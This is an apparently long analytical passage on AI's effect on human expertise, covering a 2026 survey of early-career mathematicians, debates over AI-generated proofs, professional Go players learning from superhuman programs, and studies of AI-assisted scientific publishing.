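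The announcement set off a dispute about authorship and standards, but most of the reactions collected in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) were about whether mathematicians would still be needed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, spoke at Berkeley to about 150 people, who interrupted him at every slide. He told them that the students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed.

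OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and members of the Lean community soon confirmed it. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had estimated that people and AI together would prove the hypothesis around 2050.

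At almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the hypothesis independently for nearly 12 years, compared with two in the example above, hurried out an unfinished manuscript. He had lost the chance to be first, though no employer had cut his pay.

### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers have the most to lose, because they are still deciding whether to make a career of mathematics. Dora Woodruff and two other graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began surveying their classmates for a letter to the department. The questionnaire spread, and 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, had completed it when the students published the results on 29 October.

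These are the main answers, from Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026):

| | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Motivation for research | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Getting a tenure-track post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
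| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

About 76% would also be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had been working on. Eighty-six people said they would be very unhappy, and six said they would be very happy.

The respondents used AI even though it replaced work they enjoyed. Among those who gave details, 54% had used it to prove particular results and 13% to generate complete proofs. DeepTech reports that over 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and that about 17% spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mainly because they feared falling behind in the race to publish.

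Some had also become secretive. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had been stuck on for months, and everyone agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed them a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents had stopped discussing unfinished work at conferences or listing future directions at the end of their papers. Secrecy lowers the monthly risk of being beaten to a result, but it deprives colleagues of ideas. It isn't new to mathematics. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes how Italian mathematicians in the sixteenth century won jobs through equation-solving duels, which gave them a reason to keep their formulas secret.

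The 70% reported only that their chance of staying had fallen since mid-July, not by how much. Someone whose chance fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 60% to 10%. If each of the 70% had become ten percentage points less likely to stay, and each of the 9% ten points more likely, the expected share staying would fall by about six percentage points. That would be a serious loss for a field, but far smaller than losing 70% of its young people.

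Few respondents had decided to leave. According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI and 8% had decided to. That is 21 people if the 8% refers to all respondents, or 17 if it refers only to those who had considered a change. Some who decide to leave will stay, and others may leave because they can't find a post.

People who are upset about AI also have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. If the survey reached 1,000 people and none of those who ignored it felt less likely to stay, the 187 or so respondents who did would be 19% of the total. This is an extreme case, and some of the most discouraged people may have left already or not bothered to answer. But the survey report includes a warning that its volunteers don't represent the whole field.

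Missing answers matter less. Several percentages cover only the people who answered the question. If 30 of the 268 had skipped the question about tenure, the share of all 268 who expect a harder path could be anywhere from 68% to 79%, which is still a clear majority.

The survey's timing could bias the results in either direction. It came out three weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which may have discouraged people further. But it also covered the most turbulent months the respondents had known, and people answering a question about recent changes will still be shocked by them. Romero, who otherwise reads the answers as the sign of a dying field, concedes that students may become more optimistic once things settle down.

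AI isn't the only reason to avoid an academic career. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (Powell, 2026) reported in September that fewer young American researchers were planning one, amid changes in policy on funding and international students. The mathematics survey's question about staying in the field, as Romero quotes it, doesn't ask respondents for their reasons. These policy changes could explain some of the answers, but they don't explain why respondents would be unhappy to see AI solve their problems.

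The survey can't separate lost motivation from expected loss of income, because most respondents feared both. One respondent pointed out that a university could hire a postdoc for $40,000 a year or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use. Someone who believes that will expect fewer jobs and may leave mathematics for that reason, even if she still enjoys it.

The answers about "proof digestion" come closest to separating the two. Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in turning machine-made proofs into explanations, concepts and textbooks. More than half of the respondents would rather leave than do only that. In this scenario, there is still work to do in mathematics, but people no longer find the proofs. But some respondents also doubted that anyone would pay for digestion, so concerns about money may have influenced some of these answers too.

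### Experiments that isolate motivation

Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment that varied only who people believed had done the work. The 1,511 participants in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands all saw the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. The researchers told a random half that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI had. They asked participants how meaningful the task was before and after, and then invited them to add a slogan of their own.

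The AI label lowered the sense of meaning by 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The label had a larger effect on effort. About 26% of participants offered a slogan, and the label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%. Pay can't explain the difference, because it didn't depend on who had supposedly written the slogans.

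It is less clear why the participants gave up. They rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, so they weren't put off by a standard they couldn't match. They may have felt that nobody needed their ideas any more, or that a campaign run with AI didn't deserve their help. Mathematicians are also in a different position, because someone who has spent years on a problem has far more to lose than someone giving a minute of their time, but also has stronger reasons to continue.

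Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student illustrators to draw two scenes from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. A randomly chosen 168 could use an image generator for the second drawing, while the other 51 drew both by hand. Experts scored every picture without knowing which artists had used AI, and the best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

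Access to AI cut the time spent on a picture by 24 minutes, or 0.63 standard deviations. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AI users reached a score of 53 out of 100 within 15 minutes, which took them an hour by hand. After about an hour, further work with AI hardly improved the picture, and many stopped there. Of the artists who used AI, 36% ended up with a worse picture than the one they had drawn by hand, and most of these had also spent less time on it. Some would have done worse on a second drawing even without AI, so AI isn't responsible for the whole 36%.

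The artists seem to have cared about quality as much as before, although Chen and colleagues call the result a loss of motivation. An artist was three percentage points more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had improved the picture by ten points less, and this effect was about the same with and without AI. The difference with AI was how much another 15 minutes could improve a picture. The result is therefore mainly evidence about effort, which AI can reduce even among people who still want to win, rather than about recognition.

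The same thing could happen in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. A researcher who starts from such a draft may find that another month of thought would add little that a journal would reward, and publish the draft as it is. She would lose the understanding she would have gained in that month, and nobody would notice the loss from her list of papers.

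### The Fields Medallists' declaration and its critics

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. Tao was among the first to sign, though Howlett (2026) points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

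The signatories argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because people could rarely do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. When an AI company rushes to announce a solution, it may leave out the careful write-up and the credit to earlier work. The ideas then spread only if mathematicians are willing to take them up. The signatories fear that mass production of true-or-false answers would drive away the people who do this work, and that one generation would no longer teach the next.

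According to this argument, people used to gain understanding as a by-product of competing to solve problems. If so, AI companies can reduce understanding just by winning the competition that motivated people to acquire it.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from people who solve problems because they want understanding to people who seek understanding because they want to solve problems. Gowers, a Fields Medallist himself, largely shares the second temperament and objects to the suggestion that it is wrong. People at that end of the spectrum have the most to lose from AI, and telling them they were pursuing the wrong goal won't restore their motivation.

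He has lost some of his own motivation. His group in Cambridge has been trying to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now prove interesting theorems without that understanding, so one of the main reasons for the research has gone. He still considers it worthwhile because he wants to know how people find proofs.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to look weaker with time. In one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematicians have always relied on results they haven't fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors. He sees a machine-made proof that a computer has verified as one more such result to build on, and thinks interpreting it forces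 people to decide what is worth understanding. He compares the loss of prestige to the decline of navigators' skills after satellite positioning, which few people mourn.

Nguyen is right that experts rely on each other's results, but someone used to understand each part. Klainerman gives a better reason to keep looking for human explanations. In the 1820s, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. His theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. If they had been content with Abel's correct answer, they would have missed Galois's more useful idea. Klainerman doubts that AI has yet shown it can find such ideas, though the example doesn't show that only people can.

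In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Cowen (2026) admits that he too would lose status if people could get economic insights from a machine. He still expects enormous benefits to science, most of which nobody can yet foresee. Those benefits would address worries about the stock of knowledge, but not the loss to a student who wanted to add to it personally.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich and the other writer published in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but he thinks they criticize their own profession too little. Journals compete for results, and departments judge postdocs by their publications. Mathematicians have rewarded output for decades, so they can hardly object now that machines have become good at producing it. This is the most useful of the criticisms because universities can change how they hire regardless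 of what AI companies do.

### Does a human purpose survive?

If mathematics is about understanding, there will always be something left for people to do, because a machine can't understand a theorem for someone any more than it can enjoy a concert for them. At an MIT panel in November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster argued that mathematics needs human understanding to be important (Chu, 2026, *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*).

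But a student can understand a theorem without contributing to mathematics. If she follows a machine's proof, she learns something but adds nothing to the stock of human work. She contributes if she finds a clearer explanation or a better question. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to keep doing both, though they concede that AI may eventually become better than people at choosing questions too. AI might also become better at explaining. People would then understand more mathematics with less help from mathematicians, which would hurt the profession.

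The survey shows a different weakness in the claim. According to DeepTech, respondents most often said they had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. If the medallists are right, people with these motives should be the safest. Yet more than half said they would leave if their work were only explaining machine proofs, even though that work is devoted entirely to understanding.

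One respondent's comparison may explain why. A machine's proof is like a sound bridge between two mountain tops, but someone who has never felt her way through the valley won't know why the bridge has to stand there. Gowers makes a similar point from his own experience. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive cubes. When his teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. If people gain their deepest understanding by trying to solve problems, they need problems that are worth trying. A solved problem still works for a child who doesn't know the answer, or doesn't mind that others do, but it may not work for a researcher who hoped to find something new.

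Human mathematics can still serve a purpose even if individuals lose their motive to pursue it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) bases its main argument for preserving human mathematical ability on a duty to future generations. It also argues that a community which can't question or replace the systems it relies on has lost some of its autonomy, however reliable they are. These are good reasons for a government to pay for mathematicians, but weaker reasons for a 24-year-old to become one, since the duty falls on everybody and she could leave it to someone else.

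Avigad proposes giving people new things to be first at. In August, before the declaration, he complained that the race to settle famous conjectures was drawing attention away from other uses of AI, such as finding patterns in mathematical data or building libraries of computer-checked mathematics. Many young mathematicians had learned to do this kind of work but left for technology companies, because publications in computer science did not count when they applied for jobs in mathematics. So some of the people the field is losing would have stayed if it had recognised their work. Their departure was a loss to academic mathematics, though Avigad says they are doing interesting research elsewhere.

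Universities could also credit different people. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) records Gowers's proposal in July to reward those who explain and integrate a machine's results over those who generate them. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication lists and to rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations when they hire. A candidate can't easily pass off a machine's understanding as her own while answering a colleague's questions at a blackboard. If committees followed this advice, the expected recognition in the example at the start would depend much less on who finished first, because a second or third explanation can still be valuable.

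Etingof and Gerovitch also think there will be jobs to give, because students will still want human teachers and many posts depend on endowments that a university can't easily spend on anything else. New money is scarcer. In October, the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic for mathematics and AI, but DeepTech quotes one academic's estimate that the sum would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdoctoral positions. Much of the money will go towards checking what AI has produced.

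The criteria for judging mathematicians' work will take longer to change than a student can wait. The German Mathematical Society called in November for the whole community to create new conditions for young researchers, and the mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that until the end of August, hiring had depended on who proved a theorem first. More than half of the survey's respondents thought their departments had responded badly to AI. Most departments still had no clear rules on how much AI a paper may use or how a hiring committee should judge it, so students choosing a thesis topic had to guess what would count by the time they finished.

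## Learning from a stronger machine: professional Go

Professional Go players have had ten years to adjust to machines that outdo them, while mathematicians have had only months. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The game is informative because we know when machines overtook people, archives hold every move of the major games, and a program can now grade each move.

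AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. The Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 3–0 to AI the next year. But professionals couldn't run AlphaGo themselves. They first got a program stronger than any person in February 2017, with a major update of Leela. The open-source Leela Zero followed a few months later.

### Better moves

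Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate a player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the program's own choice. The quality of a move is

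100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the quality is 97.

The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The analysis controls for differences between individual players, so the retirement of weaker players can't explain the rise.

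*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured the improvement using the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, or about 749,000 moves by 1,241 professionals. Before Leela's update, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Organisers ban programs during professional matches, so unless many players cheated, the improvement came from what they had learned beforehand.

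To improve, professional Go players seem to have needed a superhuman program that they could use to analyse their own games. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which players could practise against but which was much weaker than the best professionals. The writer Karlsson points out that play improved only about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time Leela Zero came out.

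Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo attracted less interest. Younger players won 58.5% of their games against older ones after the update, up from 53.1%. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because the younger players were gaining experience while the older ones aged. With other differences held constant, the rise was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of it.

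Weaker professionals caught up slightly with stronger ones. The bottom fifth closed up to 49% of their gap to the machine, compared with up to 45% for the top tenth. Lee Sedol, however, said in July 2026 that AI had widened differences in strength because the top players use it best, according to the Korean newspaper 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). Both could be right, because the study ends in 2019 and mostly concerns openings. If everyone plays the opening well, the harder middle of the game decides more matches.

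### Learning or memorising?

Players seem to have done more than memorise the machine's moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that no earlier game contains. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the machine's preferred line.

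These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they don't rule out smaller memorised pieces. A player who has memorised Leela Zero's top move will sometimes differ from KataGo, and the first test then counts the move as the player's own. Similarly, a board that is new as a whole may still have an empty corner where both players can play a sequence they memorised.

In *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, Ashe, a former Go teacher, argues that professionals haven't become stronger in any deeper sense. Ashe reanalysed the data and found no improvement after move 60, when players can no longer rely on memorised openings. Choi and colleagues' figures are compatible with this. Younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. If both averages come from the same games, about two thirds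 of the extra improvement came in the first 30 moves, and the rest could all have come before move 60.

Players may still understand some of what they copy, even if they don't improve later in the game. Choi and colleagues suggest that the opening offers the most to learn, because a nearly empty board has the most possible moves and is the hardest to judge. The evidence supports the conclusion that professionals got better at openings, partly through memory and partly through judgement, but it is doubtful whether they got better at the rest of the game.

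Match rates can also overstate how much players copy AI. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. But 40% of opening moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice, and most of those were played before such programs existed. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, but good players and good programs often agree because the best move is obvious. The change in match rates over time is better evidence of copying. After Leela's update, the share of younger players' moves that matched the program's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' share. For moves among its top five choices, the difference was only 1.8 points, so the younger players were learning the program's first choice in particular.

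### New openings, but fewer of them

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from all earlier games in the record. If a game's first nine moves match those of an earlier game but its first ten match none, move 10 is its novel move. The novelty score is 60 minus the move number, here 50, so an earlier departure scores higher.

Novelty tends to fall over time because each new game adds to the record of past play, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017. A game's novel move used to be 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the stage of the game and the player. That difference then shrank to about 0.09 points. The jump in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, as if those games had come before the human ones. So players weren't just replaying whole sequences from the AI games, though they may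 have taken individual ideas from them.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined the corner patterns called *joseki*, exchanges that players traditionally regard as fair to both sides. They counted the first eight moves in the first contested corner, using a database of about 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular patterns quickly fell out of use once players could check them with a program. A pattern that had been almost unknown before 2017 became the most popular and soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. The new patterns were better balanced than the inherited ones, so players' knowledge of which exchanges were fair had become more accurate.

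Players also became much more alike. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total, but their share then rose to as much as 37%. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to players going from using 200 patterns equally often to using 20. The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns accounted for 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 53% for the bottom tenth.

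Novelty and convergence can rise together because novelty measures how much a game differs from past games, while convergence measures how similar it is to other games of its time. Suppose players divide their games equally among ten old openings. Earlier generations explored these so thoroughly that a typical game first departs from the record at move 12, which gives it a novelty score of 48. A program then recommends a new opening, and 70% of games adopt it. The opening is no longer new after the first such game, but hardly anyone has explored what follows, so a typical game that uses it departs from the record at move 8 and scores 52. The average score across all games rises from 48 to 50.8, while the share of the most popular opening rises from 10% to 70%.

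The two studies also cover different parts of the board. Players can combine the same few corner patterns in a new order, which makes the whole game novel even though each corner is familiar. The rise in novelty may be temporary, because it will again take longer to reach an unplayed move as players explore the new openings. Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, which is too early to tell whether this has happened.

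The loss of variety may not matter much for the quality of play, since some of the discarded patterns gave one side a worse chance of winning. It matters more to players who wanted a style of their own. Professionals now train to reproduce AI's moves and can hardly compete without it, according to Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026). But during matches they also spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation helps less and players still have to find their own moves.

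### Lee Sedol left, but the tournaments continued

Just after losing to AlphaGo, Lee said the match had made him realise "that I must study Go more", according to Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. He retired three years later. The online bibliography *‘AlphaGo’ directory* lists his 2019 interview with the news agency Yonhap, with a headline that gives his reason as "Unable to Win over AI Go Players". He could still have played other people for prize money, but he could no longer be the best, however well he played.

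Lee has since given a second reason. In an MIT Technology Review passage discussed in a chess forum thread, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (smatovic, 2026), he explains that he learned Go as an art and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". This objection would apply even if he could beat every machine by memorising enough of its moves.

In August 2026, Lee described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI, but said there was no need to panic (연, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*, 2026). A few weeks later, he compared the difference in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown that the better people understand AI, the faster they improve (장, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화*, 2026). Shin is also much younger, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

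One champion's retirement is weak evidence of how many people AI drove out. Others kept playing, and sponsors kept paying them. Choi and colleagues report that Shin Jin-seo won about $921,000 in 2020 and Japan's top earner about $1.18 million. In June 2026, the LG Cup, an international tournament, paid its winner 300 million won and the runner-up 100 million, according to Star News Korea (2026).

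But prize money goes to a few stars, so it is a poor guide to how many people play. The three Go studies analyze moves and don't count professionals, students or viewers in South Korea, China or Japan. If fewer children had taken up the game after 2016, professional records would take years to show it. AI may have drawn some people in, since a player without the best teachers or study groups can now learn from a superhuman program at home. Fanatical Futurist reports that a woman reached the final of a major international tournament for the first time in 2022, though one player's success could have many causes.

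Chess has had longer to adjust, because the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Ashe describes human chess as flourishing online, while no more than a few hundred people at a time watch the yearly computer championship. Ashe gives no count of human players. The internet made it far easier to find an opponent or watch a match, so chess might have flourished just as much without strong programs. Its popularity is good evidence that people can enjoy playing and watching a game that machines play better, but it is not good evidence that machines had no effect on how many people take it up.

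### What human-only contests can protect

Spectators pay to see who wins a Go match, and a machine's better moves don't replace that. A machine can even be part of the attraction. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. He had five hours a game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026). He lost the first game, won the other two and received 250 million won and a car, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026). The organisers made the contest interesting by changing its rules, which a laboratory studying a disease can't do.

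A theorem, drug or design is useful whoever found it. If a machine designs a cheaper battery, buyers have little reason to wait for a human team to match it. Even people who would like to keep discovery human can't easily run it as a human-only contest, because each discovery can happen only once. Every Go game starts from an empty board, so people could still hold human-only tournaments after AlphaGo's victory.

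Human-only contests also need supervision. Ashe, who began teaching at an online Go school in 2020, estimates that about half of the students used AI in at least one game and one in ten used it regularly, although the games had no prizes or ratings. Most of those who used it were curious or lazy, and some wanted to look better to their classmates. In important online tournaments, requiring a camera stopped almost all cheating, even though a determined player could have got around it. Nobody would supervise a novelist or a chemist this way, because their work can take a year rather than five hours.

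Here is a rough comparison of Go with other activities:

| Activity | Do buyers or audiences want a person to do it? | Can they check that a person did? | Can people still do it for the same reward after a machine has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go match | Yes | Yes, with supervision | Yes |
| Live concert | Usually | Yes, by watching | Yes |
| Novel by a well-known author | Often | With difficulty | Yes, if readers still prefer the author |
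| Stock photograph | Rarely | With difficulty | Only if a buyer picks it over the machine's |
| Proof of a famous conjecture | Some mathematicians do | With difficulty | No, the first proof is taken |
| New drug | No | Seldom matters | No, unless it works better |
| Accounting software | No | Seldom matters | Only if it is better or cheaper |

In science, student olympiads and examinations at a blackboard resemble Go most closely. They test people on problems that someone has already solved, and an organiser can keep machines out of the room. Most research, however, aims to find something nobody knows yet. A foundation could offer a prize for human proofs, but it would have to set problems that machines hadn't solved and somehow check that entrants hadn't used machines.

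Few businesses resemble professional Go. Customers may pay extra to learn from a particular teacher or eat a particular chef's cooking, which gives those founders some protection from AI. Software founders lack that protection because their customers care mainly about whether the program works and what it costs. A student business plan competition could ban AI, but the winner would still have to compete with firms that use it.

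In some arts, such as theatre, concerts and live drawing, the audience can see the performer. Others, such as background music and pictures for advertisements, compete mostly on price and usefulness. Pixiv falls in between. Its users follow particular artists and the site labels AI pictures, but human illustrators still lost bookmarks after NovelAI launched. Even if an audience likes human work in general, it may not reward each artist enough to keep them drawing.

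Go is also an unusually good subject to learn from a machine. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean 2026) explains that the game has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. A program can therefore estimate within seconds how much a move hurt a player's chance of winning. A proof checker can show just as clearly whether a step is valid, though not whether the theorem was worth proving. A founder may wait years to learn whether an idea was good, and a painter may never get an answer that everyone accepts.

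Professionals also have a strong reason to learn, because they can't use the program during a match. Ashe's students could look up the next move while they played, and many did. Researchers and designers are usually in the students' position, since they can keep using AI while they work. The improvement among professionals is therefore encouraging mainly for fields that regularly make people work without AI.

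Even where contests between people survive, they may support only a few players. Choi and colleagues' sample of major Go games over five years includes 1,241 professionals from all countries, and spectators mostly follow the best of them. Mathematics employs many times that number. If mathematics survived mainly as something to watch, most mathematicians would have to do it as a hobby.

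## More papers, but more science?

No program can grade a scientific paper within seconds, as it can a Go move, so researchers who study AI's effect on science often count papers instead. Scientists who use AI publish more papers, but it is harder to tell whether they contribute more to science, because a paper can contain a person's ideas, a machine's ideas and any amount of polished prose.

Suppose a scientist works 2,000 hours a year and each paper takes her 300 hours of research and 200 hours of writing, so she publishes four papers a year. AI then halves the writing time. She could do more research and publish a fifth paper as substantial as the others. She could do the same 1,200 hours of research as before, divide it among five thinner papers and take 300 hours off. Or she could publish five full papers by having AI do a fifth of the research, which would keep her own research at 1,200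 hours. She publishes 25% more papers in each case, but she does more research herself only in the first.

AI supplies some of the ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Those developing a specific question usually brought it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a check or a revision. In the other cases they may have accepted the answer, discarded it or checked it elsewhere, and a reader of the finished paper can't tell which.

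Scientists also have a reason to put quantity before quality. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that narrow measures of productivity and the pressure to publish reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour.

### Writing with AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science).

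To detect AI-assisted writing, the researchers took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They classified a later abstract as AI-assisted if its word frequencies were close to those of the rewritten versions. They counted an author as an adopter from their first such paper onward.

Output by researchers who adopted AI rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar researchers who hadn't. These figures leave out the core AI subfields, where research was growing quickly anyway.

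Output rose most for scholars who probably find it hardest to write in English. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43.0% to 89.3%, depending on the archive. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose by 23.7% to 46.2%. If a biologist in Seoul used to leave finished experiments unpublished because an English manuscript took too long, her extra papers contain human work that other scientists would have missed. But easier writing also helps people publish weak results, and the figures don't show how many of the extra papers are of each kind.

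Polished prose has also become a poor guide to quality. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each text by its sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

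The reversal shows only that AI-assisted papers with the most elaborate prose tended to be weaker than the plainer ones, not that AI-assisted papers were worse on average. But editors have lost a quick way to sort submissions. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on authors' reputations and universities, which would hurt many of the people AI has helped to publish.

Adopters also cited a wider range of work. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and slightly less famous. An AI tool can suggest a reference that the author never opens, so a more varied bibliography is weak evidence of wider reading. Search data provide more direct evidence. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there 26.3% more often, relative to people who came through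 Google. But GPT-4 may have attracted a different kind of reader to Bing.

### Were the adopters already doing better?

Kusumegi and colleagues compare adopters with their own earlier records, so lasting differences between prolific and slow authors can't explain the increase, but another change at the time of adoption could. For example, a doctoral student who finishes in 2023 may post four papers within a few months. If the detector flags the first, the other three count as output after adoption, even if she would have posted them anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise.

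Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. They compared authors whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing with authors whose papers showed almost none. The two groups published at similar rates before 2023, but the heavy users published more afterwards. The similar earlier rates are some evidence that the heavy users weren't already more productive, but this evidence is weakened because the researchers had matched authors partly on productivity.

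But even before 2023, the heavy users worked in more fields and moved into new ones more often, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues call this "selection-plus-reinforcement", meaning that adventurous scientists were more likely to take up AI, which may then have made them more adventurous. If productivity follows the same pattern, part of the rise in adopters' output would have happened without AI.

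### AI as a research method

AI can also do part of the research itself, for example when a neural network searches medical scans for tumours. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied this use in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), since published in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which of 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 used AI. It found 310,957 (0.75%), many of which used methods older than ChatGPT.

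Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

Some of the threefold gap would exist even if AI made no difference. A scientist who publishes more has more chances to use AI at least once. If a random 0.75% of papers used AI, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of having written at least one of them, and a scientist with 100 papers a 53% chance. Hao and colleagues still found a gap among scientists whose early careers were similar, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Kusumegi and colleagues, who followed the same authors over time, found much smaller increases, though for a different use of AI.

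Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics. They mapped samples of AI papers and other papers so that similar texts lay close together, then measured how much ground each sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so researchers were gathering around popular results but building less on each other's work.

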